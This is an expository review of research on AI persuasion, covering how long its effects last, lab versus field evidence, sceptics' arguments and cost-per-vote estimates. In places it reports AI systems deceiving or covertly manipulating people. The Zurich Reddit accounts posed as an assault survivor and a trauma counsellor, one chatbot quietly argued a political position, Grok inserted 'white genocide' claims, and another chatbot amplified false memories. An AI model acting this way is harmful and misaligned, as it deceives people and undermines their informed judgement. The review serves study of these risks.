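The effect of perceived authority is hard to isolate, partly because the label "AI" suggests several things at once, including wide knowledge, no personal stake and a fixed position. Researchers could separate these by sending everyone replies from the same model and randomly varying whether the persuader is described as an AI or a person, as knowledgeable about the subject or not, and as open to changing its mind or not. Authority matters if describing the persuader as knowledgeable makes the replies more persuasive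 when the other descriptions stay the same. It helps explain AI's advantage if people also assume such knowledge when told only that their partner is an AI.

Comparing identical replies can't show how much of AI's lead over real people comes from being identified as AI. Measuring that would require a contest like the one with the debaters, in which software would randomly tell recipients that each persuader was an AI or a person, regardless of which it was. If AI led by 5 points under honest labels, detecting a 2.5-point change in that lead under false labels would take about 2,000 conversations in each of four groups, assuming a standard deviation of 20 points. The total of 8,000 is about half the number in the three political contests.

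Such an experiment could also clarify why the AI lost its lead when it had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues found that recipients rated this restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted one. The lead may have disappeared partly because recipients argued back more, thinking they were talking to someone who might listen.

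## How long the effects last

AI's lead over human persuaders shrinks greatly within a year but doesn't quite disappear. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted every recipient from the contests with debaters and canvassers. Of the 4,055 recipients in the three political experiments, 2,782 rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations.

| | Straight afterwards | Five to ten months later | 95% confidence interval for the later figure | Share remaining |
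|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's point shift | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Human persuaders' point shift | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 | 27% |

The last column divides the later figure by the earlier one. The interval for human persuaders includes zero, so their effect may have disappeared. AI's effect and its lead over people are both small but unlikely to be due to chance. The lead has the narrowest interval because it compares AI directly with people. The other two rows use the control group, which was smaller and so adds uncertainty.

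The 14% and the 5% don't establish that AI's influence lasts longer. AI may still be ahead only because it started with a larger effect. If AI and people had each kept 20% of their effect, AI's would now be 2.6 points and people's 1.5, a lead of 1.1, and all three numbers fall within the intervals.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect fades faster, though they had some reason to expect it would. Opinions that people change without much thought tend to change back sooner, and long, rapid messages leave little time to think of objections. They also argue that participants who were only telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear would be unlikely to still be doing so months later.

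Nearly a third of the recipients did not return, which could have inflated AI's measured effect if the people it had persuaded least were the most likely to drop out. However, people returned at similar rates after talking to AI and to humans. AI's lead also remained in two statistical checks. One gave more weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones, and the other used pessimistic assumptions like those for the original drop-outs. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but they used the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments.

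In the charity experiment, participants got another £1 about four and a half months later and decided again how much to give. By then, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. People who had talked to AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so AI may still have had a small advantage. Fading matters less when people act immediately, as in this experiment, where Save the Children keeps what they gave on the day.

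### How quickly opinions drift back

Much of the fading seems to happen early. In the *Science* experiments on what makes AI persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again after one month. By then, 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% every month, far less than 1% would be left after ten months, rather than the 14% found in the other project. The two projects used different models and participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts much longer than the rest.

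A side experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, fits this pattern. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The favourable chatbot moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60% of that effect (0.101 standard deviations) remained three weeks later.

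*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect that did not fade over two weeks. Participants talked to both a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one, and the researchers measured how far their moral judgements moved as a proportion of their first ratings. The difference between the two chatbots' effects was about 11% straight afterwards and 13% at the follow-up. But the follow-up comparison included only about 45 people, and its statistics imply a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points, so the effect could have almost vanished or nearly doubled by then.

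### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

The best-known evidence of a lasting effect comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Its method was much the same as that of the later *Just the Facts*. Believers rated their own theory from 0 to 100 before and after an AI argued against it. In the first experiment, 60% of the believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which had read their reasons for believing it, and the other 40% discussed a neutral topic with it. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

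In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7), and in the second by 12.3 points more (10.1 to 14.7). In both, participants lost about 20% of their initial belief. Most still leaned towards their theory. In the first experiment, 27% ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

Costello and colleagues questioned participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. Average belief at two months was within 0.03 points of its level immediately after the conversation, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the reduction would have been 12.7 points. No human persuader took part, so the experiment can't show that an AI's corrections last longer than a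 person's.

In 2026, *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a problem under investigation. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the rules for including participants differed between the paper and its analysis code, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected files in their online archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers rather than 2,190, and the archive's summary still gives a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The point figures above come from the uncorrected version, so they may change slightly.

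Other experiments make it unlikely that these errors caused the fall in belief. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results twice at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). Ballot and colleagues, a separate team, also reduced belief in Covid-19 conspiracy theories. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, who include members of the original team, report the same for antisemitic theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a test on days-old theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

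It is less clear why conspiracy beliefs stayed down when political opinions drifted back. The shorter delay can't be the whole reason, because the political opinions had lost more than half their shift within a month. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs may have lasted because GPT-4 Turbo refuted the specific evidence each person relied on. Someone who learns that a suspicious photograph shows a different building has little reason to trust it again, but someone persuaded to support a higher pension age will keep hearing good arguments against it. No experiment has tested this explanation by giving the same people both kinds of conversation.

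How long an effect lasts depends partly on what people hear next, because a correction can undo even a durable change. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The AI substantially raised belief as well as lowering it, but a later correction reversed the rise.

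### False memories after a week

The witness-interview experiment in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* included a second memory test a week after the first. All but six of the 200 participants took it. The table gives the average number of false memories out of five.

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
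| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

Chan and colleagues emphasise that the number of false memories barely changed in the generative chatbot group, and they suggest that false memories from chatbots may be unusually stable. But the chatbot group's lead over the other groups shrank. It fell from 1.28 to 0.82 over the control group and from 0.74 to 0.38 over the survey group. The margin of error is about 0.45, so chance could explain the remaining lead over the survey group but not the lead over the control group.

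The control group's false memories nearly doubled, although nobody had asked its members misleading questions. One likely cause is the first memory test, which mentioned the false details to everyone. A week later, some people may have remembered the robbers' car from the test and thought they had seen it in the film. Testing half of each group only after a week would show how much the first test contributed.

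Confidence in these false memories also persisted. After a week, the generative chatbot group averaged 1.12 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.79 for the scripted chatbot group and 0.68 for the control group. Both differences were statistically significant. As on the first day, though, the generative chatbot group may have scored higher partly because more of its members had false memories. It is also unknown whether the effects of a human detective's suggestions would have faded faster.

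### Forgetting that it was an AI

People can discount a claim because of its source only if they remember the source. Suppose a man who distrusts chatbots learns from one that a local hospital is about to close. He doubts the claim at first, but a month later he may remember it and forget that it came from a chatbot. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, in which a message gains influence as people forget its unreliable source. It could weaken the protection that DiGiuseppe and Robison found when they warned people of ChatGPT's political bias. They measured beliefs right after the conversation, so their study couldn't detect whether the protection faded later.

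Forgetting the source wouldn't undo all of that protection. If the man looked up the hospital right away and found that it was staying open, he could still remember the correction. Forgetting does more harm when the warning comes late. Someone who learns in June that a chatbot was biased can't recheck what it told them in March if they no longer remember which claims came from it.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that people often lose track of what they came up with alone and what came from working with AI. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people for short ideas on problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then for a sentence about each idea. Participants did each step sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with new ones, and said whether each idea and each sentence had come from them alone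 or from working with AI.

People were worst at remembering an idea's source when they had used AI either to think of the idea or to write it up, but not both. Their odds of naming the source correctly were 95% lower when AI had helped only with the idea, and 86% lower when it had helped only with the writing, than when they had done both alone. Someone who was right 90% of the time about unaided work would be right about 31% of the time in the first case and 56% in the second. Participants also overestimated their accuracy. Zindulka and colleagues didn't include human writing partners, and older research has found that people also claim their partners' ideas as their own after brainstorming.

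Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, tested memory for things that people had only read. They showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements in mocked-up pages from six websites, three written by AI, such as ChatGPT, and three by people, such as Wikipedia. After another short task, participants took a surprise test. They recognised the statements well but seldom knew which site they had come from. The researchers estimated that when participants had forgotten the site, they still remembered whether its author was AI or human 0% of the time for AI sites and 12% of the time for human sites.

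The gap between 0% and 12% is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that people forget AI sources more readily than human ones. Metzger and colleagues add that participants may have ignored the sources from the start, since nobody had asked them to pay attention to where the information came from. Still, if people forget both kinds of source, any disadvantage an AI has from being distrusted should shrink with time, as should any advantage a respected human expert had.

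### Repeated conversations

Many people talk to a chatbot every day, so the combined effect of repeated conversations may matter more than how long the effect of one lasts. If each conversation moved someone 10 points and 40% of the accumulated shift survived each month, monthly conversations would sustain the shift, which would level off at about 17 points right after each conversation and 7 just before the next.

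That calculation assumes that the fifth conversation persuades as well as the first. Later conversations may persuade less if the AI runs out of new arguments or if people become wary, as quiz takers did after catching Claude making a false argument. But people may also come to trust a familiar assistant more.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations that could help show how long the effects last. In spring 2025, 770 Italians discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with the same AI model once a week for four weeks, and reported after each session how far their opinion had changed. But the study had no control group and no human persuader. The 770 were also only 29% of those who had registered, and people who found the conversations pointless may have been the first to leave. In addition, the AI's instructions were to point out fallacies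 and keep to the subject, rather than to win people over to a particular view.

Velez and colleagues ran a longer randomised test. They built a chatbot for everyday use, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some had a version that quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This shifted opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end shifted them by 0.36.

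Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up, but this was a weak test of repetition because many participants heard the argument rarely or never. Only 60% had any conversation that mentioned basic income, and the average was 3.0 such conversations for people whose chatbot argued in favour and 1.8 for those whose chatbot argued against. Much of the exposure also came late, which left little time for an effect to build up. After five weeks, only a third of participants had encountered the subject. A few passing remarks evidently have less effect than one real argument, but eight open arguments in eight weeks might have a very different effect.

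## Whether laboratory results carry over to ordinary life

Almost all the evidence that AI persuades better than people comes from experiments in which researchers paid volunteers to have a conversation. Such results could mislead if an experiment has so few participants that luck explains its result, if its participants are unlike other people, or if it puts them in a situation that rarely arises in ordinary life.

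Sample size is no longer a serious problem in persuasion research. Hackenburg and colleagues tested more than 42,000 people in the *Science* experiments, and Chen and colleagues tested 19,145 when they compared newer models. It is still a problem in memory research, where the MIT experiments had only 36 to 50 people in each group. But a bigger sample only reduces random error. If paying people to listen makes an AI look 5 points more persuasive, a study of a million people will contain the same error.

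### Unusual participants

The recipients in the contests with debaters and canvassers had all signed up to a research website, and many took part several times. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI also led in recipients' first sessions, so repeated participation doesn't explain its lead. They could not test people who would never join such a study.

An experiment by Velez and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the type of participant matters. Among registered voters recruited by email, one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a separate test on Prolific, conversations on the same subject shifted opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another. The type of participant may not explain the whole gap, because the voters had already used the researchers' chatbot for twelve weeks. Chen,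 Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, also found signs in their transcripts that people from Prolific were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who had responded to adverts on Meta's social networks.

Using Prolific volunteers affects the size of AI's lead more than whether the lead exists. If Prolific users are twice as easy to persuade as other people, whether by AI or by humans, AI's 4.6-point lead over elite debaters would be 2.3 points among other people. The lead would disappear only if Prolific users respond unusually well to AI in particular, perhaps because they are used to reading long texts on a screen.

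### Paid attention

The experimental setting is a bigger worry. Recipients were paid for a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas a voter can delete an unwanted message. The freedom to ignore messages could reduce AI's persuasiveness more than people's, because AI's lead depended on long, fast replies. Someone who reads only the first 50 words of a 300-word reply gets about as much text as a human debater would have typed. No experiment has tested whether AI keeps its lead when readers can stop at any time without losing anything.

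Typed conversation also happens outside the laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that volunteers use texting software to hold two-way conversations with voters. The unusual part of the experiments is that nearly everyone replied.

### The sceptics' case

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, thinks getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. These difficulties would limit good uses of AI as well as bad ones, since a chatbot that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory is little use if believers won't talk to it.

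Linch gives more weight to AI's visible influence than to the experiments, and estimates that AI's overall persuasive ability is probably between that of a typical person and a typical professional. This is compatible with AI's victory over champion debaters because Linch's definition of persuasion is much broader than the one used in the experiments. It includes attracting attention, building relationships and inventing ideologies that spread. An AI could win every typed debate and still be worse at these than a good salesman or preacher.

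In Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the argument rests on missing evidence. If campaigns and intelligence agencies have had superhuman persuaders at their disposal, their influence should be visible by now. Tadepalli looks for it in several places:

- Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the 2026 American midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and did badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points.
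- One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more.
- OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models described five operations. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

Tadepalli concludes that the experiments measured "easy-mode persuasion", with recipients who had volunteered their attention and probably didn't hold their views very strongly.

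The advertising evidence is weak. The experiments tested AI's ability to converse, which a campaign does not use when it makes a video with AI. Elections also depend on many things, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the adverts. The results make a large effect unlikely, but there could easily have been a small one.

The texting campaign is much better evidence because it used the same medium as the experiments. For every 100,000 voters it targeted, about 1,700 replied and 170 to 340 stayed for an hour or more. The reply rate counts against AI's advantage over people only if human volunteers sending the same messages would have got more replies, and human persuaders also struggle to get attention. The sceptics therefore have a good case that AI's influence on elections has been limited, but a weaker case that people would have done better.

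### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is that experiments and campaigns have not yet shown all that AI can do. Research is slow, so published results often describe models that companies have already replaced. In the 2025 *Framework* experiments, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign adverts. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison in August 2025 with four newer models. These raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for the video. Less than a year of progress had changed the result, although the study compared a conversation with an AI to a short video, not to a conversation with a person.

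Linch cites two results as a further sign that models have untapped persuasive ability. In a test by OpenAI, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments as better than about 78% of human arguments from a Reddit debating forum. When other researchers secretly used GPT-4o on the forum itself, it outperformed about 98% of users. But the gap may reflect a difference in measurement rather than in the model's ability, because the first figure is based on ratings of quality and the second on how often people changed their minds.

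Another reply is that covert influence is hard to detect. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. People noticed at once, but they might not notice a chatbot that favoured some arguments over others. The writing-assistant experiments support this, since most participants thought the biased suggestions were reasonable.

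Velez and colleagues found that the chatbot that quietly argued about basic income aroused some suspicion. Its users rated it 0.13 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" them than users of the unmodified version rated theirs, a larger difference than the shift in opinions. They were also 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it, though they used it about as much. Differences this small would be hard to see without a control group. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect such a change by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

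The last reply is that a small effect can matter when it reaches many people. Velez and colleagues treated one question about basic income as a ballot and estimated that eight weeks of subtle argument would move the vote by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for one openly persuasive conversation. One point among ten million voters is 100,000 votes, and a company that already runs a popular chatbot would not have to pay for anyone's attention. However, the interval around the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect on votes may be zero. The researchers also chose a subject that comes up easily and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

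Politics comes up less often in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterms. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. In 100 million conversations, those rates would still mean 510,000 about elections or voting and 10,000 asking how to vote, all from people who chose to ask.

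### Real candidates

Some experiments have kept the paid volunteers but made the decision more realistic. In research published in *Nature* in December 2025, David Rand and colleagues had chatbots campaign for leading candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Nature Asia reports that the 2,306 American participants first said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that supported one of the two and had been told to be respectful and factual.

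404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of video adverts from the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on Harris supporters. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports an average shift of about ten points in Canada and Poland. Rand told AFP, in an interview carried by The Star's *Studies* (2025), that roughly one in ten respondents in those two countries switched when asked how they would vote that day.

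Because the candidates were well known, these effects are hard to dismiss as opinions on subjects participants had never considered. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not recur in a real campaign, where voters also hear from the other side. The comparison with adverts is less reliable because, as Chen and colleagues note, the figures for adverts came from earlier studies with different participants and settings. In their own experiment on immigration, which tested AI and a video on the same kind of participant, AI's effect was one and a half times the video's, rather than four times.

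### Real petitions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, an AI spent about seven minutes trying to get each person to sign a real petition, such as one against facial recognition or the risk of nuclear war. Signing meant going to a separate page, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation. Participants could give up at any point. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

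The versions of AI that changed opinions most differed from those that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Supplying information about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for winning signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for an AI that could mix all the strategies.

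These correlations don't prove that the two effects are unrelated. With only eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they won, which makes any correlation harder to detect. There is clearer evidence that opinion and action differ in the fact that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the rise in signing came mainly from people who already supported it. The AI seems to have won over some doubters and also got existing supporters to act.

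AI's lead over debaters in changing opinions therefore doesn't guarantee a lead in getting people to act. The charity experiment did find such a lead, using an AI instructed to explain what a donation achieves. The petition experiments didn't compare AI with human persuaders, and signing a petition during a paid survey is easier than going out to vote.

### A secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a study much closer to ordinary life, without permission. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months, ending in March 2025, the researchers used AI-run accounts to post 1,783 comments there without telling anyone. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, they measured success by "deltas", symbols that posters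 award to comments that have changed their view.

The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to iAfrica. They also noted that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This supports the argument that covert influence is hard to observe.

The setting was realistic, but the comparison with people was unfair. The human competitors were whoever happened to comment, including people who wrote one quick line, and they had no prize to win. The team also had to exclude more than half the posts it had commented on because they were later deleted. If people who weren't persuaded deleted their posts more often, the success rate would be too high. Also, unlike most people who receive a campaign text, visitors to this forum have asked for counterarguments.

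The AI also lied about who it was. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes accounts that posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch thinks this makes the test more realistic, because people who misuse AI will lie too. That is a good point about the harm AI could do, but the lying makes it harder to compare persuasive skill, because the AI could invent any experience while people were mostly limited to their own.

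Forum users had not consented to take part, and the researchers' instructions to the AI falsely stated that they had. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The university stood by its approval of the study but warned the lead researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts used in the experiment and prepared legal demands.

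The forum's moderators opposed publication because they feared it would encourage more secret experiments. The researchers argued that their findings could help protect people from manipulation, but they eventually decided not to publish. Because the study was not published, its result is only a tentative sign that AI can persuade people who don't know they are in a study, and the three-to-six-fold figure is not a reliable measure of how much more persuasive AI is than people.

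### How many people an AI can reach

A persuader's total influence depends on how many people it contacts, what share of them talk to it, and how often it persuades those who do. Experiments usually measure only how often it persuades them. The 2025 *Framework* paper by Chen and colleagues also measured what share of people talk to an AI, by running a Meta advert that offered $1 to chat with one. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 102 wrote the AI at least one message and 73, fewer than 1%, wrote at least two.

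In one of the paper's experiments, a chat with Claude 3.5 and a three-minute video of a teacher each left support for the immigration policy about 5 percentage points higher a month later. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot's effect would be just as large outside the experiment, but that a video advert would have only 1% of the video's effect, because viewers of real adverts pay little attention. The table applies their figures to 100,000 people.

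| | Advert for a chatbot | Video advert |
|---|---|---|
| People who see the advert | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People who chat or watch | 885 | 100,000 |
| Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | 5 | 0.05 |
| Votes gained | 44 | 50 |

The chatbot has a hundred times as much effect as the other method on each person it reaches, but the two methods gain about the same number of votes. On these figures, showing the chatbot advert to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 votes.

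Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to guess how much of a video's effect would survive outside an experiment, and used the lowest answer, 1%. The median was 14% and the highest was 60%. At 14%, the video in the table would gain 700 votes, about 16 times as many as the chatbot.

In the basic-income experiment, limited reach only partly explains the quietly arguing chatbot's small effect. Assigning voters to this chatbot raised the share who encountered its argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people it reached, a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. The effect may be smaller partly because the chatbot's remarks were short. Its sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the AI in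 the open conversation.

### What a persuaded voter costs

The same assumptions underlie the often-quoted estimate that AI persuades voters more cheaply than ordinary campaigning does. Dividing the cost of each view or conversation by its effect gives the cost of one extra vote.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect, in percentage points | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
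| Chatbot, through an unpaid invitation on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through the $1 offer on Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the journal version gives a range of $48 to $75. Prolific is the cheapest source but has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for around 5,500 votes.

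The ranking depends almost entirely on the assumption that a video advert keeps only 1% of its experimental effect. If it keeps 2%, a vote costs $50, and at the experts' median of 14%, a vote costs about $7. Video adverts are therefore cheaper than any of the chatbot methods if they keep more than about 2% of their effect. If the chatbot's effect also fell to 14% of its experimental size, a vote won by chatbot would cost about $340 to $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's real effect and chose a cautious figure for the videos. Their estimate shows that AI could be competitive under assumptions that favour it, but it is not good evidence that AI is cheaper.

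Using better models changes the estimate less than changing these assumptions does. If the newer models' effect is one and a half times as large and lasts just as long, the chatbot's cost falls by a third, to between $32 and $49.

The result is clearer when the AI is compared with a human persuader in the same chat window instead of with the video. Finding someone willing to talk costs about $2.59 either way, with the $1 offer. Running the AI adds around 5 cents, while a person earning $15 an hour adds $3.50 for a 14-minute conversation. If both are equally persuasive, a vote costs about $122 with the person and $53 with the AI. A person who handled several conversations at once would narrow the gap. But in text, an AI only has to be about as persuasive as people to replace them.

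### Field evidence that could settle the dispute

The sceptics and their critics disagree about what happens when people aren't paid to listen. A charity or campaign could test this with its ordinary text messages. Everyone would get the same opening message, which would disclose that an AI might answer. Software would then choose at random whether each person who replied talked with an AI, talked with a trained human or had a short exchange on another subject. Because they all replied to the same message, the people in the three groups should be alike. They could stop at any time, and a separate survey some weeks later would ask for their opinions.

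Detecting a 2.5-point difference between the AI and the human would take about 1,000 people in each group, assuming a standard deviation of 20 points. At a reply rate of 1.7%, the organisation would have to text about 176,000 people to get 3,000 replies, or twice as many if half of those who replied ignored the survey. That is a small number for a national campaign. If the AI still influenced people more than the human did, the sceptics would be right only about reach. If not, its laboratory advantage would seem to depend on participants being paid to read.

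In a second comparison, researchers could use the opening message to tell half the people that an AI is writing and the other half that a volunteer is. This would show whether fewer people reply to an AI, which could cancel out any advantage AI has once a conversation starts.

Such effects would be far harder to detect in election results. A video advert is assumed to shift the vote by 0.05 percentage points, and detecting a difference that small in an evenly split vote would take nearly 16 million people in each group. So if no swing is visible in 2026, that isn't evidence against effects of that size. Donations and petition signatures are easier to count, and organisations already record them.

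Researchers lack data on how often the chatbots people already use argue for a position. Companies could publish how many conversations touch on a disputed subject and let outside auditors check the answers for bias. Velez and colleagues recommend that future assessments of AI persuasion measure how often people are exposed to it as well as its effect.

Effects on memory would need a different test. A police force introducing AI-drafted reports could randomly choose which incidents get an AI draft and which the officer writes up unaided. Researchers could later compare what officers remember with body-camera footage to see whether errors in the AI drafts distorted their memories. No experiment has yet tested this with events that people lived through.
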